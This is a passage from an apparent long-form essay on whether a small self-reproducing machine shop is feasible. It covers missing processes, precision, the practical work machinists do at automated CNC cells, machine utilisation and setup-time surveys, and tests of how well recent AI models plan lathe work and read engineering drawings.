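Feynman hopes to lower the cost by learning from experience. In many industries, unit cost falls by a steady percentage each time cumulative output doubles. If the thousandth pack cost $1,000 and the cost fell by 20% with each doubling, the billionth would cost about $12. That estimate is probably too optimistic, because factories already make cameras, motor controllers and computer chips in enormous numbers, so manufacturers have already found most of the easy savings on the pack's contents.

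Metzger and colleagues encountered the same problem when considering launch costs. In their fastest case, lunar industry grows to 40,000 tonnes with only 41 tonnes launched from Earth. If imported electronics still made up 5% of that mass, they would weigh 2,000 tonnes. In their model, lunar industry therefore makes 90% of its electronics in the third generation and all of them by the sixth. They estimate that even computer chips, though light, would become too expensive to launch within a few decades.

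### The chain of missing processes

The obvious remedy is to make the vitamins too, but the machines for that add parts of their own. Freitas and Zachary give a condition for whether this process ever ends. Suppose that making each kind of part adds, on average, λ new kinds of part to the list, because of the extra machinery. Starting from N kinds, the full list is

N × (1 + λ + λ² + …) = N / (1 − λ)

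provided that λ is less than 1. If λ is 1 or more, the list never ends. With N = 1,000, the total is 2,000 kinds when λ is 0.5, 10,000 when it is 0.9, and 100,000 when it is 0.99. The existing economy shows that the list does end somewhere, since machines make all of its machines. How small a self-sufficient set of machines could be, Freitas and Zachary regarded as unknown.

A commenter on Feynman's essay who had worked at a company trying to automate its machining argued that a factory able to make almost any metal part still could not fully reproduce itself. The commenter said it would also need circuit boards, computer chips, plastics, lubricants, refined metals and wire, as well as the processes used to make them.

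A factory makes wire, for example, by pulling a metal rod through a series of dies, each with a slightly smaller hole. The dies must be much harder than the metal, and the commenter doubted that anyone could make one with a lathe and a mill. The usual method is electrical discharge machining, which erodes hard metal with sparks. It requires a power supply full of electronics, an insulating fluid and electrodes. The wire then needs insulation, which Feynman thinks is the only use that requires plastic, and making plastic takes a chemical plant.

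A steel mill also needs a lining of refractory material, which stays solid at very high temperatures, because molten steel would destroy an ordinary container. The NASA appendix specifies alumina. Steel balls grind it to a powder with grains under a thousandth of a millimetre, a magnet removes the iron that wears off the balls, and an acid or alkali keeps the grains suspended in water. The mixture goes into a porous plaster mould that draws out the water. The piece is then fired in a kiln, which needs a refractory lining too. Small ovens avoid most of this, but another commenter pointed out that their heating elements need a special alloy such as nichrome.

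Computer chips come first on everyone's list of vitamins. Freitas and Merkle quote the reason, that many tons of equipment produce only a few ounces of chips. One commenter suggested settling for 1980s chips, but added that even those need a couple of dozen exotic, extremely pure chemicals. The NASA team allotted 7,000 kg of its 100-ton factory to making microelectronics, a figure from a personal communication.

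Feynman ends several branches by going back to older methods, and he thinks four sizes of screw and about six alloys would be enough. Before carbide, machinists cut steel with high-speed steel, which they could soften, reshape and harden again when it wore down. Commenters replied that high-speed steel contains uncommon metals and is difficult to heat-treat, and that many hobbyists use simpler steels that wear out faster. High-speed steel is also slower than carbide. It usually cuts mild steel at about 30 metres a minute, while coated carbide cuts it at 150 or more. While an Autofac is cutting, giving up carbide could cancel the whole fivefold gain from making the machines smaller. Importing carbide looks like the better choice, since an insert weighs only a few grams.

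Feynman's list was not final either. He added abrasive powder only after a reader asked how the Autofac would keep its precision, and he mentioned neodymium magnets in the comments but never added them to the list.

### The dispute over simplification

Several critics thought Feynman was simplifying the wrong thing. One argued that the industrial economy is already a self-reproducing machine, and that it uses moulded plastic and carbide because specialists found them cheaper. Replacing these materials with steel should therefore raise costs. Another asked whether an Autofac could afford to use ten times the energy and produce ten times the waste of specialised plants, which keep metal hot between steps and reuse their scrap.

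RepRap's history supports the critics. According to Hackaday's *Getting it right by getting it wrong* (2016), almost no RepRap owners print other printers, because a mass-produced printer costs much less than printing the parts and buying the rest.

Feynman answers, as he did about size, that fast copying matters more than efficiency. This answers the complaint about energy, but it is much weaker against the complaint about time, since a process that takes ten times as long also delays the next copy.

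Suppose a shop spends 20% of its copying time on motor plates, and a punch press would cut this to 1%. Each copy must now include a press. If making the press adds 5% to the work, copying takes 100 − 19 + 5 = 86% as long as before, so the more complicated shop copies itself faster. If making the press adds 25%, copying takes 106% as long, and the shop is better off without it. But if ten shops share that press, it adds only 2.5% to each shop's work, and copying takes 83.5% as long. More specialised equipment can therefore be worthwhile in larger groups of machines.

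Freitas and Merkle modelled a similar choice for hypothetical factories that build with single atoms. A factory of specialised mills copied itself in 1 second, while one of the same mass made of general-purpose arms took 40 seconds. Most of that gap comes from their assumption that a mill needs a fortieth as many atoms as an arm. They note that other plausible figures give times of about 3 and 5 seconds. The specialised factory also loses nearly all its flexibility. The model can't reliably predict the ratio of copying times for a machine shop, but it does show that a simpler factory isn't necessarily faster.

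Jackson Wagner, the commenter who wanted a factory a thousand times larger, pictured a network of steel mills, power plants and workshops. Its size would depend on transport. A planner who can send five container ships a year to Baffin Island should design a factory that fills five ships. Wagner saw little point in building a self-sufficient factory in Shenzhen, where suppliers of every component are nearby. Self-sufficiency makes sense where shipping is expensive or people are costly to support, and the best design would differ from place to place. The Sahara, for example, has sand for glass and sun for solar panels, but less exposed iron ore than Baffin Island.

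Jones and colleagues on the RepRap team make a related argument from biology. They observe that nearly all living things depend on other species, and ask why a machine on Earth should be designed not to. They designed their printer to depend on people, who help it reproduce and get useful printed objects in return, much as bees pollinate clover and get nectar. This is a good argument against pursuing closure for its own sake, but it doesn't help if the aim is to grow faster than the suppliers can.

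The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Feynman's plan already includes a steel mill shared by thousands of Autofacs, and he told one critic that he could build a rolling mill later. Metzger and colleagues would put the machines that print computer chips in a single laboratory and carry the products to other sites. Small general-purpose machines could do the early copying, and specialised plants could join them once there were enough machines to share the cost. Wagner expected even a superintelligent AI, if it had to start on Baffin Island with few imports, to begin with something like the Autofac and make it steadily larger and more complex. The two sides still disagree about how soon the specialised plants become worth building, and knowing how long the small shop actually takes to copy itself would do much to settle that.

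### Precision from one copy to the next

Even a factory that can make all its own parts might make each one slightly worse than the original. Growing from one Autofac to a billion takes about 30 doublings. If errors grew by 10% with each doubling, they would end up 17 times as large. An error of 6 thousandths of a millimetre would become a tenth of a millimetre, which is too large for any bearing to fit.

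One commenter asked whether an Autofac could make a drill bit as good as the one it already had, 0.03125 inches thick and accurate to a ten-thousandth of an inch (about 2.5 thousandths of a millimetre). Feynman replied that toolmakers solved the general problem between 1750 and 1840, when they went from handmade tools to machines accurate to thousandths of an inch. An Autofac would only have to apply their methods a little in each generation to maintain its accuracy.

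The most important of these methods is lapping. A worker spreads oil and fine abrasive on a surface called a lap and rubs the part against it. The high spots touch first, so they wear away first, and each pass removes very little. Lapping can produce an accurate part without an accurate machine to guide the movement, and Feynman would have the robot's arms do the rubbing.

Lapping two plates against each other makes them fit, but one may end up slightly domed and the other slightly hollow. This is why toolmakers use three plates. Let a, b and c be the height of the bulge in the middle of each plate, with a negative number for a hollow. If every pair fits, then

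a + b = 0, b + c = 0, c + a = 0

and the only solution is a = b = c = 0. All three plates must be flat. (Workers also turn the plates between rounds, because some twisted shapes would otherwise pass the test.) The English engineer Joseph Whitworth, who described a version of the method in 1840, preferred to scrape off the high spots by hand.

Other shapes improve in similar ways. Balls rolling between two plates with abrasive become rounder and closer in size, because the largest carry the most load and wear fastest. A long nut rests on many threads of a screw at once, so their individual errors largely cancel, and a lathe guided by such a nut can cut a more accurate screw than its own. Feynman would check the results by looking along an edge, or by pressing a part against a flat plate to see whether light gets through.

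Lapping can make something flat or round without any outside reference, but it can't establish how long a millimetre is. If a colony of Autofacs copied its measuring tools from one generation to the next, the sizes of its parts could drift even if every surface were perfect, and parts from distant branches would stop fitting one another. The simplest remedy is another vitamin, a set of hardened steel blocks of known length, which could be used to check the tools of many Autofacs.

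RepRap is weaker evidence on this point than it seems. Jones and colleagues report that the copy worked as well as its parent, and that an owner can use adjusting screws to make each new printer as accurate as the last, so quality need not decline. But much of the printer's accuracy comes from its steel rods, belts and motors, which were bought new from ordinary suppliers for each generation. An Autofac that ground its own bearings and cut its own screws would be a much harder test, and its robot would have to judge, as a toolmaker does, where to rub and when to stop.

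## What a machinist does that a machine tool does not

A CNC machine tool can repeat its program all night, but the parts come out right only as long as the metal is where the programmer expected it, the cutting edge is sharp and nothing gets in the way. Most of the work people still do at a CNC machine is maintaining those conditions.

The commenter who listed the processes missing from Feynman's design is a manufacturing engineer who writes as anithite. In the discussion under *It's time for a self-reproducing machine*, anithite described a former employer that had been trying for more than a decade to automate its machining completely. Its robotic cells combined machine tools with parts cleaners and coordinate measuring machines, which measure a finished part by touching it at many points. The cells commonly ran for six hours or more with nobody touching the machines, though some needed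 frequent attention. This is one person's account of one unnamed company, but it is unusually useful because it lists the jobs that people had to do and gives the frequency of several of them.

### Holding the part

A loose part can slide in three directions and turn about three axes. A typical fixture stops all six motions with six points of contact. Three points underneath set the part's height and keep it from tipping, two along one side set its sideways position and keep it from twisting, and one at the end stops it sliding lengthwise. Clamps then press the part against all six. A fourth point underneath would usually make things worse, because the part could rock like a four-legged stool on a rough floor.

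*Design and Implementation of Fixtures for Milling, Shaping and Drilling Operations* (2025) explains that a good fixture also reduces vibration and puts each new part in the same place as the last. One of the simplest holders it covers is the V-block, a groove that centres a round bar. Even in a V-block, the height of the bar's centre depends on the bar's thickness. In a 90-degree groove, a bar that is 0.1 mm thicker than the last one sits with its centre 0.07 mm higher, so a slot cut at a fixed height is 0.07 mm too low on the bar.

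The clamps must hold the part against the force of the cut. Suppose a lathe cuts 2 mm deep and advances 0.25 mm with each turn, removing a strip with a cross-section of 0.5 mm². Cutting steel takes very roughly 2,000 newtons per square millimetre of that cross-section, so the tool pushes on the part with about 1,000 newtons, the weight of a 100 kg man. The lathe's jaws hold the part by friction. If the friction coefficient is 0.2 and the jaws grip at the diameter being cut, they must press with at least 5,000 newtons in total, and a machinist would want perhaps twice that.

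When each jaw of a three-jaw chuck presses with about 3,300 newtons, a solid shaft barely deforms. But a steel ring 60 mm across and 30 mm long, with a wall 3 mm thick, bends inward by about 0.1 mm under each jaw and outward by nearly as much between them. Even if the lathe bores a perfectly round hole in the bent ring, the hole will go out of round when the jaws open. A machinist who expects this grips more gently and takes lighter cuts, or fits soft jaws and bores them on the lathe to the ring's exact diameter, so that they press all the way around it. The machinist has to bore the jaws again for a ring of a different diameter.

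Software can already do some of this planning. *Automated Process Planning for Turning* (2019) describes a method that searches for ways to grip a part on a lathe, with the contact points spaced evenly around the axis. If an earlier step has milled a flat or a slot into the part, each jaw may meet a different shape, so the software has to find a starting rotation at which every jaw has enough to hold. The method covers only two-jaw vices and ordinary chucks. Custom fixtures would need their own geometric reasoning.

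Other researchers have tried to make the fixture itself more adaptable. *Development of a Shape-memorable Adaptive Pin Array Fixture* (2020) proposes a bed of pins that can hold several differently shaped parts in one configuration. *Optimized Synthesis of Snapping Fixtures* (2019) uses a part's shape to generate a one-piece holder that is easy to 3D-print and that the part snaps into. Because this holder has to flex to let the part in, it is probably better suited to assembly than to a cut that pushes with 1,000 newtons. Work on the problem continues in *Planning a Shared Modular Fixture Layout Across Robotic Disassembly Stages* (2026), which looks for one arrangement of fixture elements that can serve several steps as robots take a product apart.

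The standard way to save time on the machine is to have a worker bolt the next part to a pallet at a bench while the machine runs another job. The pallet then locks into a socket on the machine, which puts it in almost exactly the same place each time, and an automatic changer can swap pallets without help. The trade magazine Modern Machine Shop surveys North American shops every year and compares the best-scoring fifth, its "Top Shops", with the rest. In *What It Takes to Be a Top Shop* (2014), 67% of the leading shops used quick-change fixtures, compared with 41% of the others, and 78% used fixtures that hold several parts, compared with 61% of the others. These devices let the machine spend more of its time cutting, but someone still has to decide how to hold each new part, make the holder if none exists, and check that the part is sitting properly before tightening the clamps.

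### Changing tools and worn inserts

Changing tools is among the best-automated jobs in the shop. A milling machine keeps its tools in a magazine and changes them in seconds, and some controllers check that the right tools are there before a job starts. SME's *Rush Job No Prob* describes a controller from the German company Heidenhain that reads the program for a rush job and checks for every tool the program requires.

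The magazine doesn't keep the tools sharp. Hot steel rubs against the edge of an insert under great pressure, and the faster the cut, the hotter the edge. Machinists estimate the effect with a formula that the engineer Frederick Taylor published in 1907:

v × Tⁿ = C

where v is the cutting speed, T is how long the edge lasts, and n and C depend on the materials. For carbide cutting steel, n is often about 0.25, so the life of an edge varies as 1/v⁴. Cutting 20% slower makes it last about 2.4 times as long, and each cut takes 25% longer. A shop that wants to run through the night may find that a good bargain.

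A shop can also load duplicate tools to replace the ones that wear out. If a job uses eight tools and each lasts four hours, running through a 16-hour night takes 32 tools and a 64-hour weekend takes 128. Some large milling machines have room for that many, but the turret of an ordinary lathe holds about a dozen. In either case, a person restocks the machine afterwards.

At anithite's company, an operator went in once or twice a shift with a screwdriver and a box of carbide inserts. The larger milling cutters carried five to ten inserts each, and someone used a T-handled wrench to give them fresh edges. The screws are small, and a single chip left under an insert tilts it or raises its edge, so a robot arm would have to do more than turn a screw.

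Getting parts back to size after replacing an insert takes longer than the replacement itself. Even a precision-ground insert may differ from the last one by 0.025 mm. On a lathe, a tip that sticks out 0.025 mm too far makes the part 0.05 mm too thin, because the error applies to both sides of the axis. The bearing seat on the motor shaft in the first section could vary by only 0.011 mm. So the machinist leaves a little extra metal, takes a trial cut, measures the part, corrects the tool's position in the program and cuts again. According to anithite, operators spent 30 to 60 minutes on this after a change of inserts.

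A tool presetter shortens this by measuring the tool before it goes into the machine. In a Modern Machine Shop survey, nearly 60% of leading shops used one, compared with 36% of the rest. At anithite's company, presetting was good enough for rough cuts, which had wider tolerances. Finishing cuts still need a trial because presetting can't account for how far the tool and the part will bend away from each other under load. Some of the remaining work is data entry and arithmetic, and anithite has also written about automating a process for setting tool positions.

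The Autofac could avoid inserts by using high-speed steel tools, which its robot could regrind. But each regrind would shorten the tool slightly, so the robot would have to locate the tip again. High-speed steel also usually needs sharpening more often than carbide needs replacing.

### Clearing chips

Steel tends to come off in a continuous ribbon. The metal roughly doubles in thickness as it shears, so the cut described above, at 180 metres a minute, would produce about 90 metres of ribbon a minute. A minute's ribbon contains only 90 cubic centimetres of steel, but in a loose tangle it can fill 50 times that volume, or 4.5 litres. Broken into short curls, the same steel takes up about seven times its solid volume, or 0.6 litres.

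Breaking the chips is therefore most of the job. Most inserts have a groove moulded behind the edge that curls the chip tightly enough to snap it. When a chip of thickness t bends to a radius R, its outer face stretches by a fraction of roughly t/2R. A roughing chip 0.5 mm thick, curled to a radius of 2.5 mm, stretches by 10% and may well break. A finishing chip 0.2 mm thick stretches by only 4% in the same curl and tends to stay whole. Each groove shape works over a limited range of cuts, and chips of soft, ductile alloys are hard to break at almost any setting.

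A jet of high-pressure coolant between the chip and the tool lifts the chip, bends it further and washes the pieces away. In the 2014 survey, 70% of leading shops had machines with high-pressure coolant, compared with 44% of the others. Some lathes can also rock the tool back and forth so that it briefly leaves the metal, which cuts the ribbon into lengths. A conveyor under the machine carries off whatever falls onto it.

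None of this removes a stringy chip that has already wrapped around the part. On jobs that produced such chips, operators at anithite's company cleared a tangle every 15 minutes.

Small chips cause a different problem by tilting the part. If a chip 0.1 mm thick lies on one of two supports 50 mm apart, a surface 100 mm long ends up sloping by 0.2 mm. According to anithite, operators dealt with this by cleaning now and then and hoping for the best. Better-equipped fixtures blow air through small holes in the supports. A part that sits flat seals the holes, which raises the pressure. If a chip holds the part up, air leaks out and the machine stops. This prevents a bad part, but someone then has to come and find the chip.

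### Measuring, correcting and cleaning

Many machine tools can measure their own work with a touch probe, a fine stylus that the machine holds like a cutting tool and moves until it touches the part. The controller compares the reading with the drawing and shifts the next cut to make up for wear.

Heat limits the probe's accuracy. Steel grows by about 11.5 millionths of its length for each degree Celsius, so a 300 mm length of the screw that positions a machine's table grows by about 0.017 mm when it warms by 5 °C. A probe on the same machine is positioned by the same screw, so it can miss the resulting error. A separate measuring machine in a room at a steady temperature avoids this problem, but a person or machine has to carry the part there, and the part needs time to cool.

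Dirt on a part can also make a good measurement system cause scrap. Suppose the motor shaft's bearing seat, with its limits of 11.989 and 12.000 mm, comes out at 11.995 mm, near the middle of the range, but a speck of dirt 0.010 mm thick is stuck to it. The reading is 12.005 mm. The controller moves the tool in to remove the extra 0.010 mm, and the next seat comes out at 11.985 mm, too thin to use. This kind of error happened at anithite's company, and each bad reading led to one or two scrapped parts.

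A program that corrected only half of each error would make the next seat 11.990 mm, just inside the limit, but it would also be slower to correct for real tool wear. Measuring again after a suspicious jump is better still, but if the speck hasn't moved, the second reading will match the first, whereas a machinist would look at the part and wipe it.

Parts washers are standard equipment, and the company's cells had them. They work best on surfaces that the spray can reach. Blind holes trap fluid and chips, and a burr folded over an edge can stay attached through a wash and come loose later in a bearing. Robots can remove burrs that are in the same place on every part. The robot's path has to change when the burr grows with tool wear or moves because a worker changed the order of the cuts.

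### Moving parts between machines

A manufacturing text from Penn State advises moving parts as little as possible, because a part may go to the wrong place or be damaged on the way. The text does not mention that each move also requires releasing the part and gripping it again, and every new grip adds a small error in position.

Machine builders have taken the same advice. Modern Machine Shop's *Stop Batching* points out that tool changers, rotary tables and extra spindles all let a machine do more to a part in one setup. A five-axis mill can tilt its table or its tool to reach five sides of a block, but the sixth side is against the fixture, so the block still has to be turned over once. A twin-spindle lathe avoids this for turned parts by passing the part to a second chuck, which grips the finished end while the lathe cuts the other end. A multitasking machine, which both turns and mills,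 could make the whole motor shaft, including the key slot, without anyone carrying it from lathe to mill.

A robot arm can load and unload machines all day if the parts arrive in the same position each time, but carrying parts around a shop is harder to automate. The plan at anithite's company was for a central system to take customers' orders, schedule the work, and send parts between operations on driverless carts. The carts sat idle for more than ten years. The obstacle was apparently the tasks around the carts rather than the driving. Even the simple ones proved nearly impossible to automate completely, and a cart is of little use if a person has to be at both ends of the trip.

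### Noticing that something is wrong

A machinist near a lathe notices, without trying to, signs that the cut may have changed, such as a new whistle, a smell of hot oil, or chips that have turned from straw-coloured to blue.

Machinists learn early to recognize the sound of chatter. The tool vibrates slightly and leaves a wavy surface. On the next turn it cuts through those waves, so the chip thickness and the force on the tool rise and fall. If the new vibration lags behind the old waves by the wrong amount, each turn makes it stronger, and the machine becomes very loud within seconds. Changing the spindle speed changes the lag and often stops the chatter, and a small adjustment can be enough. A report on the technical challenges of machine tools from NIST, the US standards institute, treats chatter as a separate subject from tool wear and failure.

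In many cases, a microphone or an accelerometer can detect chatter, and a laser beam or a contact switch can show whether a drill still has its tip. The most common way to detect wear is to measure the power drawn by the spindle motor, which rises as the edge dulls. This works well for heavy cuts. The roughing cut above takes 1,000 newtons at 3 metres a second, or 3 kW, so a 20% rise is 600 W and easy to see. A finishing cut, which sets the final size, may take only 60 newtons and 180 W. A 20% rise is then 36 W, about a quarter of one percent of what a 15 kW motor can deliver, and friction in the bearings can easily vary by more than that as they warm up.

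Many problems start away from the cutting itself. In one case on the list from anithite's company, measurement software lost the data for a whole run, and production stopped while people measured 100 parts again. People also deleted files by accident, with the same result. Sometimes nobody had finished the CAM program for the next scheduled part, and the operators had to find other work for the cell or leave it idle. If nobody had properly checked the tool's path before a program went to the machine, the tool could hit something solid. Elsewhere, anithite mentions faulty pallet-loading code that locked up entire cells. The machines also had ordinary breakdowns, some of which anithite blamed on bad design.

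For now, AI in machine shops mostly helps with programs and planning. American Machinist's *The Future of Machining* describes software agents that adjust a process when tools wear unexpectedly, but presents them as a future opportunity.

### What the interruptions cost

In an eight-hour shift, one 30-minute reset takes up 6% of the machine's time, and two one-hour resets take up 25%. A company could survive either loss, and this one was making a lot of money. The cells still beat manual production, anithite says, because robots are consistent and don't take breaks.

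On the same figures, an operator who did nothing but resets could look after 16 machines at best and four at worst. The number of operators would therefore have to grow as fast as the number of machines.

Chip tangles are an even clearer example of a problem that takes little labor to fix but prevents unattended running. If an operator spends a minute clearing one every 15 minutes, the machine loses about 7% of its time. With no operator from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m., the machine stops at 10:15 and loses 97% of the night. The company's six-hour runs must therefore have come from other cells, or from parts whose chips broke properly.

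If stops come at random, M hours apart on average, the chance of running for t hours without one is

P = e^(−t/M)

A cell that stops every six hours on average has a 37% chance of completing a six-hour run and a 7% chance of completing a 16-hour night. To complete nine nights in ten, it would have to average about 150 hours between stops, which is 600 times as long as 15 minutes. Stops from different causes add up, so ten unrelated faults that each occur once every 60 hours will together stop the cell every six hours, and fixing only one of them will make little difference.

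Feynman accepted the whole description and could imagine a pair of robot arms doing every job in the first part of the list. Software faults worried him less, since developers could fix each one centrally and for good. He was less sure about problems that need a person's judgement, because each Autofac's calls for help must become at least half as frequent every time the number of Autofacs doubles. It is tolerable for an early Autofac to need help every 15 minutes, but a year and ten doublings later, the average Autofac would have to go 256 hours between calls. Feynman called this "a hope and only a hope".

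### How much machines run today

MachineMetrics sells equipment that reads data directly from the controls of machine tools, so its figures don't depend on managers' memories. In its *State of the Industry Report*, which covers thousands of machines at hundreds of US companies, average utilisation in 2022 was 25.9%. Most companies were at 17–20%, and a few reached the sixties. Use peaked at about ten in the morning, was lowest at four, and dropped at weekends.

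Those daily and weekly dips suggest that the percentage is a share of all hours in the week. If so, the average machine ran about 44 hours out of 168, close to one person's working week. That fits Feynman's assumption that a robot working around the clock could get about four times as much out of a machine shop.

Survey results support this. In Modern Machine Shop's *Top Shops Executive Summary* (2015), the typical shop outside the leading group had its machines in production for 10 hours a day and cutting for 65% of their uptime, which comes to 6.5 hours of cutting, or 27% of the day. The MachineMetrics sample consists of the firm's own customers, but MachineMetrics cites an estimate that it covers more than 1% of the more expensive CNC machines in US production.

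When the MachineMetrics data appeared in American Mold Builder, the most common reason for downtime was a shortage of operators, though machines also sit idle for other reasons, such as a lack of orders.

Unattended machining is no longer rare. Zelinski notes in *How to Succeed at Lights-Out Machining* that some plants have always been able to run unattended through the night, and according to AMT, the US Association for Manufacturing Technology, 71% of leading shops now do at least some unattended machining. In most of these shops, people spend the day loading pallets, replacing inserts and proving programs so that the machines can run at night. The number of pallets they prepare determines how long the machines can run.

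### Why an autofactory is harder than a production line

Every problem in this section is much easier when the next part is the same as the last. A car plant can spend months perfecting the fixture for one part because it will make that part a million times. Its engineers choose inserts and speeds that break the chips of the part's alloy, and they put a sensor wherever something has gone wrong before.

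Job shops, which make parts to order, have less of that advantage. Surveys of these shops define setup time as the gap between the last good piece of one run and the first good piece of the next, which includes changing the fixture, loading tools and getting the sizes right. In 2014 the median was 37 minutes at leading shops and an hour at the others. Averages are higher because a few setups take very long. An earlier *Top Shops Executive Summary* gives 77 and 138 minutes. In Modern Machine Shop's *2025 MMS Custom Report Sample* (2025), about four-fifths of responses still averaged more than 30 minutes per setup. In its figures from a year earlier, about a fifth averaged more than four hours.

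Job shops do so many setups that Modern Machine Shop wrote in February 2026 that they "mass produce setups" rather than parts. They can tolerate the setup time because they seldom make only one of anything. The 2025 report shows median batches of 50 pieces in one group of shops and 100 in the other. An hour's setup adds 1.2 minutes to each part in a batch of 50, but a full hour to a part made singly.

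An Autofac building one copy of itself would be an extreme job shop, because it would need most parts only in ones, twos and fours, apart from screws and bearing balls. If it had 1,000 different parts, the number the NASA team guessed for its far larger factory, and each part needed two one-hour setups, the setups alone would take 2,000 hours, or a machinist's working year. Feynman also estimated one machinist-year for building a full-sized shop, but that year had to cover cutting and assembly too.

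The five-week schedule is tighter. It allows 840 hours, and if the robot spends half of them on setups, each setup can take at most about 13 minutes. Working at one-fifth scale would save some of that time, but it would not shorten the time the robot spends thinking.

MIT's *Auto Machine Shop* (2024), a class project, set a similar target. A customer would upload a design, and the finished part would be packed and ready for collection in less than ten minutes plus the machining time, even if it was the only one of its kind. The students wanted a single part to cost about as much as one from a large order. These design goals give a fair idea of what an autofactory would have to achieve a couple of thousand times for each copy of itself.

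The Autofac has one advantage over a job shop because it makes the same 1,000 parts every time. It never has to quote for an unfamiliar design, and once someone has found a good way to hold a part, every later Autofac can use it. Much of an ordinary setup is spent finding such methods. But the Autofac must also make the special fixtures that hold the parts. If a quarter of the 1,000 parts need their own fixture, and each fixture has four parts, the first Autofac must make another 1,000 parts before it is properly equipped. Each copy then needs its own set of fixtures, unless several Autofacs share one.

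Highly automated shops sometimes decide that a job isn't worth automating. Aerotech Machining in Georgia, which won an award for its machining technology in 2025, machines its smaller parts unattended and uses software to schedule the jobs. Modern Machine Shop's *Where Manual Turning is as Valuable as CNC* (2025) reports that the shop had also bought a new manual lathe, as part of a plan to match each machine to its task. An autofactory could use a manual lathe only if its robot turned the handles.

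Growth would eventually ease the problem. A thousand Autofacs could divide the list so that each set up for one part and cut a thousand copies, which would nearly eliminate setup time. The colony would then work much like a production line, but it would also have to carry each of a million parts to the right shed, the kind of work for which anithite's company bought the carts.

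## How much of a machinist's work AI can do so far

An autofactory would need AI both to plan how to make each part and to handle the metal. Planning means choosing how to hold the part, which tools to use and what order to make the cuts in. Handling means putting the bar in the chuck, tightening the jaws and clearing away the chips. AI has become fairly good at some kinds of planning, but robots still handle things reliably only where people have arranged the work to suit them.

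### Planning a simple part

In April 2025, the leading AI models could not plan how to make a part that most job-shop machinists would have considered routine. For *Frontier AI Models Still Fail at Basic Physical Tasks*, Adam Karvonen, an AI researcher who has machined prototype parts for rocket engines, asked them how to make a thin brass part on a three-axis mill and a two-axis lathe. The part had two flat faces and some threaded holes near one end, and a hole drilled across it near the other.

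Most models failed before machining became relevant because they could not work out the part's shape. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic missed the flats or described holes that did not exist. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro identified most of the features in about one attempt in four. Karvonen could then judge, for the first time, how well a model planned the machining when it had the shape roughly right, and the plans were bad.

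The part was more than ten times as long as it was thick, and Gemini overlooked how easily it would bend. If a lathe holds a bar of length L and thickness d at one end, a sideways force F moves the free end by

δ = F × L³ / (3 × E × I), where I = π × d⁴ / 64

and E is the stiffness of the metal, about 100,000 newtons per square millimetre for brass. The part was about 4.8 mm thick. Suppose the tool pushes it sideways with only 10 newtons, the weight of a one-kilogram bag of sugar. A bar three times as long as it is thick, the point at which machinists start to take care, moves by 0.004 mm. A bar ten times as long as it is thick moves by 0.14 mm. Because it bends away from the tool, its tip comes out 0.28 mm too thick, and it may also start to chatter.

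When Karvonen asked about chatter, Gemini suggested the textbook remedy, a tailstock, which steadies the free end of the part by pressing a point into it. On thin brass, that pressure can bow the part. A better solution is to start with a bar 19 mm in diameter, four times the final diameter, and cut it to size in a single deep pass from the free end, contrary to the usual advice to take several light cuts. The metal between the tool and the chuck then stays at full diameter, and because stiffness rises with the fourth power of diameter, it is 256 times as stiff as the finished part.

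Gemini's plans for holding the part were often physically impossible. It usually proposed gripping one end in a collet block, a clamp that holds round bars and has flat outer sides so that it fits in a vice. The mill would cut the flats and their holes, then someone would turn the block by 90 degrees so that the mill could drill the cross-hole. But the cross-hole goes in the end that the block is gripping, so the mill still can't reach it after the turn. Someone has to take the part out, grip it by the other end and line up the finished flats again so that the new hole is at the correct angle to them.

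Karvonen found smaller mistakes too. Some plans called for a drill so wide that it would hit a shoulder before its tip was on centre. Others let the finished part drop off the lathe onto its own delicate threads. Karvonen considered writing a plan one of the easiest parts of a machinist's job, so these failures suggested that the models would do worse at the rest.

By 2026, AI models could sometimes plan how to machine an easy part. *Frontier models can (sometimes) plan how to machine simple parts* describes a test that Andy, a mechanical engineer who co-founded the company Amodo, built over a weekend. Models including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and a version of Gemini worked from two engineering drawings of parts to be made on a lathe. Each model had to list the operations in order, with the tool, positions and dimensions for every cut. A program then applied 30 to 50 pass-or-fail checks,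 such as whether rough cuts came before finishing cuts and whether each diameter was within its tolerance. The test used one judge, and newer models have since replaced all the models in it.

A plan has to pass nearly all of these checks to be of any use. After trimming the end of a bar, for example, a machinist sets the lathe's position readout to zero at the new end. If the plan leaves out that step and the cut removed 1 mm, every later length is wrong by 1 mm. Suppose a model passes each of 40 checks 98% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that a whole plan is right is

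0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 45%

and getting nine plans in ten completely right would take 99.7% on each check. Real mistakes are not independent. Forgetting the tailstock makes a plan fail several checks at once, so a model that learns to remember it could improve suddenly. A few mistakes are also harmless, such as choosing a chuck with four jaws where three would do, which only takes longer to set up. Even so, Andy found that most plans scoring between 95% and 100% contained at least one error that would ruin the part.

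No model produced a working plan for the harder part, and many attempts did not end in an answer the program could score. Claude Opus 4.6 was especially likely to get lost in a long chain of reasoning.

The models did better with workholding than Gemini had a year earlier. Andy offered them a bar that was long enough for the finished part but left only 5 mm for gripping it and cutting it off, and every model rejected it every time. They also usually got the order of the cuts right and aimed for the middle of each tolerance. But they were poor at planning ahead. The lathe should turn the outside of the bar at least 2 mm past the end of the part to leave room for cutting it off cleanly, and most models left this out more than half the time. Asking them to check their own work did not raise their scores, even when Andy added 20 lines of hints about common mistakes.

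### Reading the drawing

On the harder drawing, models sometimes confused a diameter of 12 mm with one of 8 mm. Mistakes like this are common. *LED-BENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 377 questions about large engineering drawings. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, answered 59% of the questions about mechanical drawings correctly.

Li and colleagues sorted a sample of the errors and found that 47% came from failing to work out how things in different places or views were related, 17% from attaching information to the wrong object, and only 12% from misreading a local detail such as a number or symbol. But poor image quality may have caused more of these errors than this breakdown suggests. When four models were given enlarged sections of each drawing along with the whole sheet, their average score rose from 36% to 49%. The drawings were also unusually demanding,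 because Li and colleagues chose ones that supported complicated questions, and a drawing of a single shaft should be easier.

Newer models still make elementary mistakes with pictures. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of the same question. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text.

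These percentages make the problem look somewhat worse than it is, because Kelly and colleagues started from questions that at least one model had already got wrong. Inconsistency is still a serious fault in a machinist. A factory with 1,000 different parts needs every drawing read correctly, and a model that reads a drawing correctly once may misread it the next time.

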